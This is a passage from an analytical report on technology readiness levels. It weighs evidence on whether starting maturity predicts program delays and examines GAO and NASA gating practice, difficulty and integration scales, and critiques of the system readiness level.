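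Most of that drop comes from one technology, the tiltrotor, which lets the V-22 Osprey aircraft take off like a helicopter and fly like a plane. It took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. Without it, the spread before level 6 is only a little wider than the spread after. A technology that starts at a higher level still has fewer steps left where delay can occur, but these histories are weak evidence for a sharp threshold. A sponsor still can't dismiss the tiltrotor as an outlier, because a 22-year wait at one step would ruin a plan with a fixed date.

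The second assumption held in a larger set of 582 Army technologies, where the steps differed clearly in average length. But the dates came from project plans, so they show only how long the Army expected each step to take. The researchers added random noise to imitate the usual gap between plans and results, which is reasonable but can't replace records of how long the steps actually took.

The third assumption matters a lot to a sponsor who wants to extrapolate from a field's fast progress so far. In the NASA histories, technologies that moved quickly through one early step tended to move quickly through the next, up to level 5. After level 6, knowing how long a technology had spent on its early steps barely helped predict how long the late ones would take. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this is because engineers take over from the laboratory around level 6 and start building the technology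 into a working system.

Their best forecasting method, which predicted a technology's next steps from its past, had an error only 15 percent lower than guessing the median every time. They recommend using the median until someone has more data.

The 19 histories also exclude technologies that never reached level 6, so a forecast based on them only estimates how long a technology will take if it succeeds. Héder's illustration of how many technologies drop out along the way shows how many failures such a forecast can miss. For a technology at level 2, the chance of never reaching level 6 may matter more than the average time it would take.

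### Later evidence from weapon programs

Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, tested GAO's advice on weapon systems in full development. They found that systems that started development at level 7 or above were less likely to fall behind schedule than systems that started lower. Technology maturity affected schedule change but not cost change. Design maturity, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, affected both.

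The split between cost and schedule is a little surprising, since both grew in BAT and Comanche. But GAO selected only a few cases, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. The schedule result is the important one for someone with a deadline.

In his dissertation of the same title, Katz found that GAO's stricter standard made a difference, but he found no evidence that the Defense Department's own guidance on maturity affected cost or schedule. The department may set its bar too low to help, or the effect may have been too small for the study to detect.

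The result for design maturity is consistent with a later finding. In 2020, GAO reported that schedules grew by an average of 11.6 percent for programs that had completed a preliminary design review of the whole system before development, compared with 46.3 percent for those that hadn't. Programs that hold the review early may also be better run in other ways, so the review itself probably explains only part of the difference. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* for 2026, GAO still recommends that programs in a hurry start with mature technologies.

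Two more recent studies found links between levels and schedules, but neither really tests whether the starting level predicts delay. *Exploring Performance in Science and Technology Programs* (Ritschel, Drylie and colleagues, 2021) examined 43 Air Force research programs. Those whose last reported level was 6 or higher were less likely to have fallen behind schedule. But programs that go well tend to end at a higher level, so the smooth schedule may explain the level rather than the reverse.

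The researchers also found that programs at level 6 or 7 were more likely to have above-average cost growth, but only five programs were at those levels. They ran 77 tests on the levels and counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in ten, so chance alone would give about eight significant results. They found 12 and discarded seven because the samples were too small. The cost finding is best treated as a suggestion for further research.

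Kamp and Malalla (2019), in *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution*, used 151 yearly observations of 48 major defense programs. Public reports rarely give a program's levels, so Kamp and Malalla estimated them from the reviews and tests the program had completed. For example, a finished critical design review counted as level 6. They found a significant relationship between the level and schedule change, and concluded that falling behind schedule is a sign of immature technology. But a program that misses its tests automatically gets a lower estimated level, so some of this relationship comes from the method.

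They also cite 2014 work by Bailey and colleagues, who found that the engineering work behind an assessment predicted how well a program performed, but the assessment itself did not. If that is right, demanding a higher grade helps a sponsor only when engineers do the work that the grade stands for.

The US agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile also grades how ready its factories are to make each weapon component, using a separate scale of manufacturing readiness. In *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, Metcalf, Schendt and Vera (2022) tried to forecast schedules from those grades and failed. Components with high grades kept having production problems. The grades couldn't predict the schedule because factories often raised them when the program reached a milestone, whether or not they could make the part.

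Technology readiness levels worked better. Metcalf and colleagues collected records for about 400 components and calculated the mean and spread of the time each step between levels took. To forecast the time from level 4 to level 8, they added the means of the four steps and combined the spreads with a standard formula that treats the step times as unrelated. If components that are slow in one early step tend to be slow in others, as they were in the NASA histories, the formula will understate the uncertainty of the forecast for an immature component.

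Their main advance is to forecast each component separately and then estimate when nearly all of them will be ready. A typical warhead modernization has 30 to 50 major components, and the weapon isn't ready until the slowest one is. If a program has 40 components and each independently has a 95 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all 40 will be ready on time is about 13 percent.

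Metcalf and colleagues expect the last 5 to 20 percent of components to determine how far a program falls behind schedule, unless the program can drop or simplify them. They know least about these components. Their records came mainly from two programs near completion and one partway through, and include only the steps each component has finished. Components that got stuck are therefore mostly missing, and the researchers say this makes their forecasts lean toward shorter times.

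## The scale as a gate in weapons and space programs

The starting level is a poor predictor of a single program's delay, but an agency can still use it as a gate, a decision point that a program may pass only if it meets stated conditions, such as a minimum level for every critical technology. Agencies usually place the gate just before full development, because changing plans later costs much more.

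The US Defense Department and NASA both have a gate at about technology readiness level 6. NASA's projects usually pass it, but many defense programs have gone ahead without passing it or have taken a route that doesn't include it.

### The Joint Strike Fighter

In 1996 the Defense Department began the Joint Strike Fighter, now the F-35, as a single family of aircraft for the Air Force, Navy, Marine Corps and Great Britain. By 2000 it expected to spend about $200 billion on more than 3,000 aircraft and to receive the first in 2008. It planned to bring the critical technologies to low technical risk before awarding the contract for full development.

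GAO warned in *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2000) that the program's critical technologies would not be mature enough to start full development on schedule. The program office had named eight, in areas such as avionics, propulsion and weapons delivery, and all eight had been at level 2 or 3 in 1996. The Air Force's research laboratory considered level 6 an acceptable risk for starting a program and level 7 for starting full development. The program office expected none of the eight to reach level 7 by the development decision in March 2001, and expected six to be below level 6.

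The two competing contractors, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, were building demonstrator aircraft to show that one production line could make three versions, and that the aircraft could land vertically and fly slowly enough to approach a carrier. But engineers would test many of the critical technologies only in laboratories or on the ground. When both contractors ran into cost problems, the department cut flight tests and dropped some work that would have reduced technical risk.

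The program had planned a backup for one of the technologies, which it expected to be at level 5. Switching to the backup would have made the aircraft much heavier and added several billion dollars to the cost of building and operating it. GAO recommended postponing the decision until the technologies were mature.

The department disagreed, arguing that a technology's readiness level shouldn't depend on whether engineers had integrated it into this particular aircraft, which was a job for the development phase. GAO accepted this but still required the technology's own parts to be integrated with each other. A radar could have reached level 7 on an F-16, as long as its antenna, receiver, transmitter and processor already worked together at the right size and weight.

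The department also planned to put only mature technologies on the first aircraft and add the others later. This is generally sensible, and GAO now recommends something similar. But the program's main aim was an affordable aircraft, and many of the immature technologies were there to make it affordable, so leaving them out would have worked against that aim.

Finally, the department trusted its engineers' judgment more than the scale. GAO replied that the levels were objective. That was an overstatement, since reviewers often disagree about them, but in this case the program office had scored the technologies independently of the contractors, and the scores were consistent.

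The department awarded the development contract to Lockheed Martin in October 2001. The department finished the original development program in March 2024, more than a decade late and $250 billion over plan, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). GAO had correctly expected delays and higher costs. It is hard to say how much of the overrun came from the eight technologies, partly because GAO withheld their names to protect competition between the contractors.

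The F-35 did enter service, and several countries fly it. The department could wait for it, but an aircraft that arrived ten years late would have been useless to a sponsor with a fixed deadline.

### From a certification to a factor

GAO had also suggested that Congress consider withholding the development money until the Secretary of Defense certified that the fighter's technologies were ready. Congress later made certification a general requirement. From January 2006, the official responsible for a major defense program had to certify several things before granting Milestone B approval, which lets the program enter full development. One was that the program's technology had been demonstrated in a relevant environment. The wording matches level 6, one level below GAO's standard for most weapons.

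According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs*, Congress began requiring the official in 2009 to base the finding about technology on an independent review by the department's director of research and engineering. The official could waive the certification for critical national security reasons, but had to report the waiver to Congress. After 2009, the budget documents for a program with a waiver also had to state prominently that it hadn't met the requirements.

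A December 2024 act replaced "certification required" with "factors to be considered". Under the current U.S. Code, the official confirms having considered a list of factors, which still includes demonstration in a relevant environment, and sends Congress a signed written record within 15 days. Congress removed the waiver and the warning in budget documents, presumably because an official who only has to consider a factor doesn't need permission to proceed without it. A cautious official might still refuse to approve an immature program, but the law no longer clearly requires a refusal.

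The defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, kept the technology factor and removed only one factor from the list, a review by the council that oversees military requirements. The act was mostly about speeding up programs. The House Armed Services Committee Minority's *Summary for the Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) argues that programs take too long and that the system needs fundamental reform "to cut red tape".

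Two other provisions affect how early anyone learns of a problem. According to the U.S. Code, independent assessors must still identify critical technologies that nobody has successfully demonstrated in a relevant environment, but the 2024 act abolished an earlier assessment, which had listed the technologies that needed work before a program entered its risk reduction phase.

The rule for nuclear warheads is stricter, because officials must do more than consider whether a technology is immature. For programs that extend a warhead's life, the U.S. Code requires the agency in charge to set specific readiness levels for critical technologies at key decision points and to ensure that the technologies meet them.

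The Defense Department's reforms could strengthen or weaken the gate. GAO reports that the department's Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025 treats readiness assessments as an input to every program's risk management and calls for technology maturation plans in rapid programs. The strategy also allows assessments of rapid prototypes to cover only integration, which could leave the individual technologies ungraded.

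### The rapid pathway

The Milestone B law covers only major defense acquisition programs. The department also has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for producing a prototype or fielding a system within five years. Under the law, programs on this route don't count as major programs, however much they cost. The department plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the largest middle-tier programs.

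The department's policy for the pathway sets no minimum level. Under the policy, a system should be mature enough for the department to prototype or field it within five years, and the pathway isn't for programs that mainly develop technology. But programs may also use the pathway to mature a system before moving to another route. A manager could cite that provision to go ahead with a level 4 technology, even though the rest of the policy seems to forbid it.

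GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the pathway between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies, meaning level 6 or lower. Some were at level 3 or 4. Eleven programs have started since 2018 without naming any critical technologies, so assessors had nothing to grade. If those 11 are among the 40 and don't overlap with the 18, only the remaining 11 started with technologies that assessors had found mature.

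Programs that started with immature technology have mostly done badly. In its 2025 assessment, GAO examined seven that had finished the pathway, and none was ready for production or fielding. Two hypersonic missile programs have each postponed their move to the next stage by at least a year. The program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines now expects to deliver its first capability 14 years after entering the pathway.

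The F-15EX fighter did much better. Its critical technologies were at level 7 or higher when it entered the pathway, and it reached full-rate production within five years. The XM30, an Army infantry combat vehicle, joined the pathway in 2018 but didn't identify its critical technologies until seven years later. The Army then found that several were immature. The department counts the XM30's five years from 2021, when it first committed money, so about four of those years had passed before the critical technologies were identified.

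This comparison makes the gate look more powerful than it probably is. The F-15EX is a new version of a fighter that has been in service since the 1970s, while the XM30 is a new vehicle. The Air Force had less to invent, which explains both the high starting level and the quick result. If the Army had required level 7, the XM30 might have started later or been a more modest vehicle, but the Army would still have had no existing design to update.

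In July 2026 GAO recommended that rapid programs start only with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The department agreed, but GAO lists the recommendation as open.

### NASA's record

NASA expects critical technologies to reach level 6 by the preliminary design review, near the end of a project's planning phase. Senior officials then decide whether the project may go ahead, and they set the cost and schedule baselines used to measure any later overrun. A project that designs a spacecraft around an immature technology may have to redesign the spacecraft when the technology changes.

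According to GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024), 11 projects reported critical technologies in 2024, and nine of those projects had reached level 6 by the review. The projects graded themselves, and the count excludes technology demonstration projects, but the result was similar in each year from 2021.

The two exceptions went ahead anyway. The last of the Roman space telescope's nine critical technologies reached level 6 more than two years after the review. By 2024 the project had postponed the launch by seven months, to May 2027, and expected to exceed its development budget by over 12 percent. The other exception was the power and propulsion unit for Gateway, a planned space station in lunar orbit. None of the unit's nine critical technologies was mature at its review in November 2021, and two were still immature in January 2024.

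Neither case is strong evidence about the gate. Roman's setback was modest, and by 2026 the project reported no new delay and a cost slightly below its previous estimate. NASA cited hardware and schedule problems when it paused Gateway in March 2026, but it also now wanted a base on the Moon's surface. One of the main schedule risks was corrosion in the station's living quarters, which are separate from the power and propulsion unit.

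GAO's *NASA* (2026) puts the combined overruns of the 18 major projects in development at nearly $4.7 billion and 14 years, though most projects reported no new overrun or delay in the past year. The Orion crew capsule alone accounts for almost three quarters of the extra cost. Orion will leave the portfolio next year because it has flown, so the total will fall sharply even if NASA's management does not improve.

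Over the longer record, too, a few projects account for much of the cost overruns. GAO's *NASA* (2025) covers 53 major projects since 2009 that had finished development or were in its final phase. Thirty kept cost growth below 15 percent, the point at which NASA must notify Congress. Three projects in Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon, accounted for nearly $7 billion, almost half of all overruns.

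A crash program would probably resemble Orion more than a typical science mission, because it would be large, urgent and dependent on other projects still in development.

Many of the problems on NASA's projects had little to do with immature technology. NASA reset Orion's budget and schedule in 2021 partly because of the pandemic, trouble with the European Space Agency's service module, and additions to the program's scope. NISAR, a radar satellite built with India's space agency, launched more than two and a half years late. Part of its final delay came after a launch failed on a separate Indian mission and engineers had to make sure that NISAR's rocket didn't have the same fault.

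NASA's record looks better than the Defense Department's, but GAO accepts level 6 for spacecraft and expects a higher level for most weapons. Some of the 18 rapid programs might have met the standard for spacecraft, though not the ones at level 3 or 4.

### Why programs go ahead anyway

Managers often have an incentive to go ahead with an immature technology. GAO's report on the Joint Strike Fighter explained how the budget process encourages this. Department policy required a program to have money for the current year and planned funding for the next six. A manager who asked for another year to mature a technology would delay the development phase, which could endanger its funding and then the whole program. Going ahead risked an overrun some years later, when the program would be much harder to cancel.

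GAO reported in 2026 that the department still had to secure long-term funding before it understood what a program would involve. Programs also hurry to award contracts and commit money so that the budget isn't "lost" to another program. They pass their early reviews with incomplete knowledge and optimistic assumptions, so they appear to be on track.

Competition for funds also affects which technologies go into a weapon. A proposed aircraft has to stand out from its rivals, and a performance advantage often depends on unproven technology. Military users want to stay ahead of expected threats, and technologists see each new program as a chance to apply their work. By the time assessors grade the technology, it may already have helped the program win funding.

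Inflexible requirements make an immature technology hard to remove from a weapon program. The Defense Department usually fixes a weapon's requirements years in advance and measures the program against them. If a requirement depends on the immature technology, the program manager can't drop the technology without reopening the requirement. The successful companies GAO has studied reassess a product at least every six months. They sell a first version with only the essential features and add others as the technologies mature. GAO asked 23 rapid defense programs about this approach, and 14 had no plans for such a version.

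Rapid programs may also start early because they have nowhere else to develop the technology. GAO found that the department had largely used the pathway to mature technologies it considered important, because the programs had no other way to get them ready for a weapon. A strict gate would keep these technologies out of the pathway, but it wouldn't mature them. Someone would have to pay for that work separately. In January 2026, the department ordered its chief technology officer to connect its innovation offices more closely with its weapon programs.

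Raising the required level would leave most of these incentives in place. Managers are much more likely to respect a gate if being stopped there would not end their program. GAO seems to have understood this in 2000, when it recommended that the Joint Strike Fighter program mature its technologies first and "be allowed to do so without the penalty of withdrawal of funding support".

### Failures the gate doesn't catch

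The Constellation frigate was supposed to be a fairly safe choice, because the Navy based it on a ship that European navies already used. But the Navy changed the design, and it ordered six ships for over $3.4 billion before finishing the basic and functional design. After years of design changes and slow construction, it cut the planned 20 ships to two in November 2025, and by March 2026 those two were under review.

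A readiness level for the frigate's radar or engines would reveal little about this problem. The Navy had to fit thousands of parts into one hull and settle the drawings before the shipyard cut steel. GAO had recommended that the Navy check whether the design was complete before starting the second ship. That check would also have been a gate, but for design maturity, which the statistical studies also link to cost and delay.

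OCX, a new ground control system for the GPS satellites, was mainly a software project. The Space Force canceled it in April 2026, after more than 13 years and $7 billion, because it had little confidence that OCX could deliver enough capability in time. The Space Force will improve the old control system instead, and satellites already in orbit won't be able to fully use some of their most advanced features.

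GAO reported in 2019 that the OCX program wasn't acting on feedback from its users and that the list of unresolved problems was growing. A demonstration in a relevant environment can show that software runs without showing whether operators can do their jobs with it. Users have to keep trying the system as it changes, and a single grade at the start of development is a poor substitute for that.

A readiness level also doesn't measure whether a system is still worth having. Independent reviewers advised NASA to stop OSAM-1, a mission to service a satellite in orbit, partly because they didn't see enough value in its goal. New technology had contributed to the mission's delays, but the reviewers also considered the cost of finishing it and the slow pace of work. NASA announced the cancellation in March 2024.

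### Does the gate work?

Weapon programs that started with immature technology have a poor record, which is consistent with the statistical studies. But forcing a program to wait might not improve its results. Managers who mature their technologies first may also write better requirements, make more realistic estimates and choose easier projects, so they might do well even without a gate.

The best evidence for the gate would be a group of programs that it delayed and that then did better than similar programs that didn't wait. None of the main cases fits. The F-15EX was ready when it reached the gate, while the Joint Strike Fighter, Roman and Gateway's power unit weren't ready and went ahead anyway. The Joint Strike Fighter would have been a good test if the department had taken GAO's advice.

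The legal rule isn't convincing evidence either. The certification requirement applied to major defense programs for almost 19 years, and the average time from program start to first capability is now just over 12 years. Any large effect the rule had on speed isn't visible in that average, though programs might have been even slower without it, and some of the current ones began before it existed or started on the rapid pathway.

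So the record mostly shows that careful programs meet the gate, and it doesn't establish how much the gate improves less careful ones. It is stronger evidence that the scores can warn of problems. The Joint Strike Fighter's scores were available more than a year before the department awarded the development contract, and they showed a risk that the program should already have removed under its official plan. A sponsor can act on such a warning even if no law requires it to.

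## What the level leaves out: difficulty and integration

Suppose two teams each have a device at level 4, which means a rough unit works on a laboratory bench. One is a radio receiver for a frequency between two that existing receivers cover. To reach level 5, its team has to build a better unit and run it in heat, cold and vacuum, as other teams have done with similar receivers. The other is a detector that works only near absolute zero, and it has to fly on a spacecraft that can't carry a cooler. No known material does the job at a higher temperature, so its team has to discover one that does.

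Both devices have the same level because they have the same record. A sponsor with a five-year deadline could plan around the receiver, but nobody can say whether the detector needs five years or fifty. Differences like this probably partly explain why delays vary so widely among programs that started at the same level.

The steps for a single technology are also unequal. In *Predicting the Efforts to Progress on the TRL Scale*, Klessova and Engell tried to measure the typical effort for each one. They scored the step from level 3 to level 4 as 1 and the others relative to it, and the scores rise toward the top of the scale. Within a project, the person-months spent on a technology grew roughly in line with its total score, but some projects needed far more effort per point than others, partly because laboratory tests had missed important features of the real environment. They checked their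 scores on 38 developments of information technology for industry, apparently the same ones they had used to refine the scale, so the fit may be worse elsewhere. The scores also describe incremental innovations, so they could help plan the receiver but not the detector.

### Grading the difficulty

In *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty*, Mankins (1998) proposed a second, five-step grade to go with the readiness level. Each step corresponds to a probability of success in a "normal" research effort.

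| Grade | Chance of success | How to plan the work | Example: a new rocket engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 99% or more | One short effort | Twice the thrust of an existing engine |
| II | 90% or more | One approach, started early enough to try another | Survives a few firings, where the existing engine works once |
| III | 80% or more | At least two approaches, started early enough to switch to another subsystem | Survives tens of firings |
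| IV | 50% or more | Several approaches, started early enough to change the whole system concept | Takes in air and survives hundreds of firings |
| V | 10 to 20% | Basic research before anyone can refine a system concept | None; the work needs a breakthrough in a science such as physics or chemistry |

The receiver and the detector have the same readiness level, but the receiver's second grade is I and the detector's is V.

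Arithmetic supports the advice to try several approaches. If three approaches each have a 50 percent chance of success and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent. If each has a 20 percent chance, the figure is about 49 percent. But approaches at grade V may all depend on the same missing discovery, in which case trying three is hardly better than trying one.

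Mankins attached no time limit to the chance of success, so a sponsor can't use the difficulty grade to judge whether the work will meet a deadline. The percentages also assume a normal effort, so they don't show how much a crash program would improve the odds. Mankins gave no record of past projects to support the percentages. Alexander (2020) added the grade to a model for estimating the cost of early-stage technology and reported much better forecasts. Alexander added other parameters at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the grade.

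*Using the Advancement Degree of Difficulty (AD2)* (Bilbro, 2008) built on the idea with AD2, a nine-step scale for estimating how hard it will be to raise a technology from its present readiness level to the one required. The scale runs opposite to readiness levels, so 9 is the worst grade.

| Grade | What the work involves | Approaches to pursue | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The item exists and needs minor changes at most | One | 0% |
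| 2 | The item exists but needs major changes | One | 10% |
| 3 | New development, well within the team's experience | One | 20% |
| 4 | New development, similar to past work in every area | One | 30% |
| 5 | Similar to past work in all critical areas | Two | 40% |
| 6 | Similar in only some critical areas; later upgrades can supply the full performance | Two | 50% |
| 7 | Similar in only some critical areas | Several | 70% |
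| 8 | Similar only in the broadest sense | Several | 80% |
| 9 | Outside all existing experience; basic research must come first | None that anyone can pursue with confidence | 90% |

To assign a grade, assessors check whether the developers have the people, skills, tools and facilities to design, make, test and operate each part of the system. The assessment also estimates the cost and time needed to prevent a problem, which makes it more useful than Mankins's grade for setting a schedule.

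Because the grades depend on experience, two teams can honestly give the same technology different grades. A sponsor can therefore make a project easier by hiring people who have done similar work, except at grade 9, where no such people exist.

Bilbro's percentages look more precise than they probably are. They rise in almost even steps, which suggests that he set them by judgment, and he didn't compare them with project outcomes. He also related the scale to four kinds of project uncertainty, ranging from variation within a predictable range to "chaos", where unforeseen events dominate the project. A figure of 90 percent seems hard to justify for a project in chaos.

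The method still has official users. NASA applies it to any part whose readiness level falls short, and uses the results in the project's first cost and schedule plans. The final assessment, just before the preliminary design review, covers only the readiness levels, presumably because the hard work should be over by then. GAO's *TRA Guide* lists the method as a companion to readiness assessments. This official support suggests that engineers find the questions useful, but it isn't evidence that the grades predict delay.

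### Grading the connections

A system can fail even if all its parts work. NASA gives a unit a lower readiness level than its parts if engineers have never put them together, and lets senior engineers judge how much lower. Many of the experts GAO consulted think the readiness scale already covers integration, because its upper levels require a demonstration within a system. Other practitioners worry about using the levels of a few technologies to judge a system with many parts and connections.

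NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter is a standard example of the problem. Engineers had evaluated two of its technologies separately, and one used metric units and the other English units. According to *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009), the mismatch contributed to the loss of the spacecraft.

The integration readiness level is a separate grade for each connection between technologies. Like the technology readiness level, it runs from 1 to 9. At level 1, engineers have chosen the medium that will connect two technologies. At level 2 the technologies can influence each other, and at level 3 they share a common language. Level 4 adds a check that the data received are the data sent. At level 5 the technologies can start, manage and end the connection, and at level 6 they can translate between data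 formats and label units of measurement. A connection at level 7 meets its requirements, one at level 8 has passed tests in the complete system, and one at level 9 has worked on a mission.

The Orbiter shows why the middle levels matter. A number in the wrong units can pass the check at level 4, because the number received is the same as the number sent. Engineers don't have to specify the units until level 6.

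The evidence for the integration scale is mostly retrospective. Its developers applied it to the Orbiter, the Ariane 5 rocket and two cases from the Hubble Space Telescope, and found that it would have flagged immature connections. But they already knew what had gone wrong, and they didn't test how often the scale would flag problems in projects that went on to succeed.

In *Defining an Integration Readiness Level for Defense Acquisition* (2009), Sauser, Forbes and colleagues asked 33 specialists from government and industry which checks were essential at each level. The specialists singled out one check as critical at each of the first three levels: identifying the main technologies at level 1, documenting their inputs and outputs at level 2, and drawing the system's interfaces at level 3. The survey helps assessors apply the scale consistently, but it can't show whether a low grade predicts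 trouble.

Fernandez (2010) points out in *Contextual Role of TRLs and MRLs in Technology Management* that the scale also requires a complete and accurate system design before anyone can grade the system's connections. A young field seldom has such a design. Fernandez adds that the scale covers neither cost nor schedule.

Manufacturing readiness levels grade how well a factory can make the product. A working group from the Defense Department and industry designed the ten levels to roughly match the technology readiness scale. At level 4 a laboratory can produce the technology, at level 8 a pilot production line works, and at level 10 the factory runs at full rate. The scale matters most to a sponsor who needs many copies of something. Fernandez reported in 2010 that the scale had met resistance and that the department hadn't adopted it everywhere. A later attempt to forecast nuclear weapon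 schedules from similar grades failed, which is evidence against using the scale to set dates.

### Multiplying the levels

A large program that grades each technology and each connection can have dozens of grades. Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues combine them into one number, the system readiness level. They divide every grade by 9, so the highest becomes 1, and arrange the connection grades in a square matrix with a row and a column for each technology. They then multiply the matrix by the list of technology grades.

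For each technology, this amounts to a short sum. Take the technology itself and everything it connects to. Multiply each one's technology level by the level of its connection, counting a technology's connection to itself as 9. Add up the results and divide by the number of items:

score of technology i = average of (connection level between i and j ÷ 9) × (technology level of j ÷ 9)

The average covers technology i and every technology j that connects to it. The whole system's score is the average of the technologies' scores.

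The engineer Edouard Kujawski, the method's most persistent critic, worked through a small example. Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, takes three technologies at levels 9, 6 and 6. The first connects to the second at integration level 1, and the second connects to the third at integration level 7. The second technology's score is then:

(1/9 × 9/9 + 9/9 × 6/9 + 7/9 × 6/9) ÷ 3 = 0.43

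The first and third score 0.54 and 0.59, and the system scores 0.52.

Sauser and colleagues match these scores to the phases of a defense program. A system that scores from 0.40 to 0.59 belongs in technology development, one from 0.60 to 0.79 in full development, and one from 0.80 to 0.89 in production. A system that scores higher is ready for operation and support. They set the boundaries by experimenting with sample systems and were still testing those boundaries in the field when they wrote.

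Sauser and colleagues' main example uses illustrative grades for a real Navy project that links unmanned vehicles and sensors to a ship's command system. The system's 20 technologies are at levels 6 to 9, and its overall score of 0.76 puts it in full development. Technology 11 is at level 9 but scores only 0.58, which puts it a whole phase behind the system. They attribute this to its two connections, both at level 5, and say that a manager who looked only at technology levels would miss the problem.

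That is a fair point, but the score mixes two problems together. The arithmetic implies that the two technologies connected to Technology 11 are both at level 6:

(1 + 5/9 × 6/9 + 5/9 × 6/9) ÷ 3 = 0.58

If those two rose to level 9, Technology 11 would score 0.70 and move into the next phase, although nobody had improved it or its connections. A manager would have to go back to the original grades to find out what needed work.

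### Why the arithmetic fails

Kujawski's main objection is that levels are ranks. Level 8 is further along than level 6, and level 6 than level 5, but the numbers don't measure how much further. Any other numbers in the same order would record the same facts. An average or a product depends on the sizes of the gaps, so renumbering the levels can change the result even when the technologies stay the same.

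Suppose system A has parts at levels 4 and 8, and system B has parts at levels 5 and 6. Relabeling levels 4, 5, 6 and 8 as 1, 4, 5 and 6 keeps them in order.

| | Original levels | Average | New labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 and 8 | 6 | 1 and 6 | 3.5 |
| System B | 5 and 6 | 5.5 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |

System A is ahead under the original labels and system B under the new ones, although neither system has changed. Multiplying the labels also reverses the order, with A leading by 32 to 30 at first and then trailing by 6 to 20. By contrast, if one week has a higher average temperature than another in Celsius, it also has a higher average in Fahrenheit, because each scale has equal steps.

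The system readiness level has the same fault. If the two parts of each system connect perfectly, the formula reduces to the average level divided by 9, so A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.61. Kujawski's *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013) calls such operations on ranks "meaningless". The same criticism applies to the weighted averages of levels that Dubos and colleagues used in their study of delays.

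Averaging also hides weak points. Imagine a signal that has to pass through a chain of ten technologies. Every technology is at level 9, and so is every connection except one in the middle, which is at level 1, meaning engineers have chosen a medium for it and done little else. The chain can't carry a signal, but its score is 0.94, high enough for operation and support.

Adding a connection can raise the score. When Kujawski added a level 9 connection between the first and third technologies in his example, the system's score rose from 0.52 to 0.58, even though the level 1 connection was still there. The third technology's score rose to 0.73, above the 0.67 that its own level 6 corresponds to.

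### The defense, and what survives it

Sauser and colleagues compare their score to a student's grade point average, which also turns ranked grades into numbers to give an overall picture. They accept that the scores of two different systems are hard to compare, just as a 3.2 in physics is hard to compare with a 3.8 in biology, but they think a score can still track the progress of one system. They tell managers to look at the scores of individual technologies as well as the total.

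Kujawski replies that schools don't multiply grades together, and that a grade point average lets a good grade make up for a bad one, which is wrong for a technology the system can't do without. He adds that moving a sensor from level 5 to level 7 may take a completely different effort from moving a power system between the same levels.

The problem with ranks remains even when the score is used within a single system. Suppose a system has parts at levels 4 and 6, and the budget covers work on only one of them. The manager can raise the first part to level 5, which gives 5 and 6, or the second to level 8, which gives 4 and 8. These are systems B and A again, and the better choice still depends on the labels. Sauser and colleagues recommend the score for this kind of spending decision.

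They also defended the score on practical grounds. In an email that Kujawski quotes, Sauser wrote that it "has been working well with all of our customers and stakeholders" and offered to put him in touch with them. Kujawski says he never received the contact details. Customers may well have benefited from listing every connection and discussing its weaknesses, but they could have done that without multiplying any numbers. In their 2009 paper, Sauser and colleagues acknowledged that such measures had been developed faster than they had been validated.

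A rise in the combined score is still a valid sign of progress if no grade has fallen and the list of connections hasn't changed. Under those conditions the score can't fall, whatever labels the levels have. The size of the rise means nothing, though, and the original grades would show the same progress and also where it happened.

Kujawski suggests two summaries that use only the order of the levels. The first is a count of the technologies and connections at each level. The second is the lowest technology level and the lowest connection level, which are 6 and 1 in his example. With either summary, a manager would see the connection at level 1, which isn't apparent from a score of 0.52. Ranking by the lowest level also puts system B ahead of system A under both sets of labels. NASA and GAO already use the lowest level for technologies, so the objection to averages doesn't apply to their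 rule.

But the lowest level doesn't show how hard the problem is to fix. BP's untested valves, for example, needed only a pressure chamber for testing. Kujawski says his summaries don't estimate cost or schedule either.

In 2002, Mankins tried to include difficulty in a single index. As Fernandez describes it, the index multiplies the number of levels a technology still has to climb by its difficulty grade and its importance to the system, then averages the results. A technology that is five levels short but needs only routine work (grade I) scores 5 × 1 = 5, and an equally important one that is one level short but needs a fundamental breakthrough (grade V) also scores 1 × 5 = 5. Yet by Mankins's own percentages, the first is almost certain to succeed and the second will probably fail. Fernandez proposed adding manufacturing levels and a difficulty measure to the system readiness level,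 but more ranks in the formula would only make the result harder to interpret.

Planners can do arithmetic with quantities in equal units, such as dollars, person-months and the years between levels used in the forecasts for nuclear weapon components. A sponsor could likewise add up the years for every immature part and connection, using the difficulty grade to choose comparable past projects. At Bilbro's grade 9 there are no comparable projects, so any estimate of the years needed would be a guess.

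## What a field needs before a deadline makes sense

A field such as energy storage has no single readiness level, because it includes many technologies, some of which compete while others depend on each other. A sponsor who wants to set a deadline for the whole field first has to decide what to grade.

### Grading a field

Suppose a country wants to run its power grid entirely on wind and sunlight. It has to store electricity for a few minutes at a time, overnight, and from summer to winter. Batteries can store it for minutes, and power companies can store it overnight by pumping water uphill and releasing it through turbines, as they have for decades. But suppose the best candidate for winter storage has produced only laboratory results, and nobody has worked out how the three kinds of storage would run together.

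An assessor could grade this imaginary field in at least three ways:

- *By its best technique.* Pumped water is at level 9.
- *By its weakest necessary part.* Winter storage is at level 3.
- *By a complete design.* The combined system is still a concept, so it is at level 2.

Under NASA's rules for grading systems, a complete design never gets a higher grade than its best technique, so someone applying for money will probably cite the technique's grade. A sponsor with a deadline needs the grade for the complete design. Pumped-water storage, for example, won't get a country through the winter on its own.

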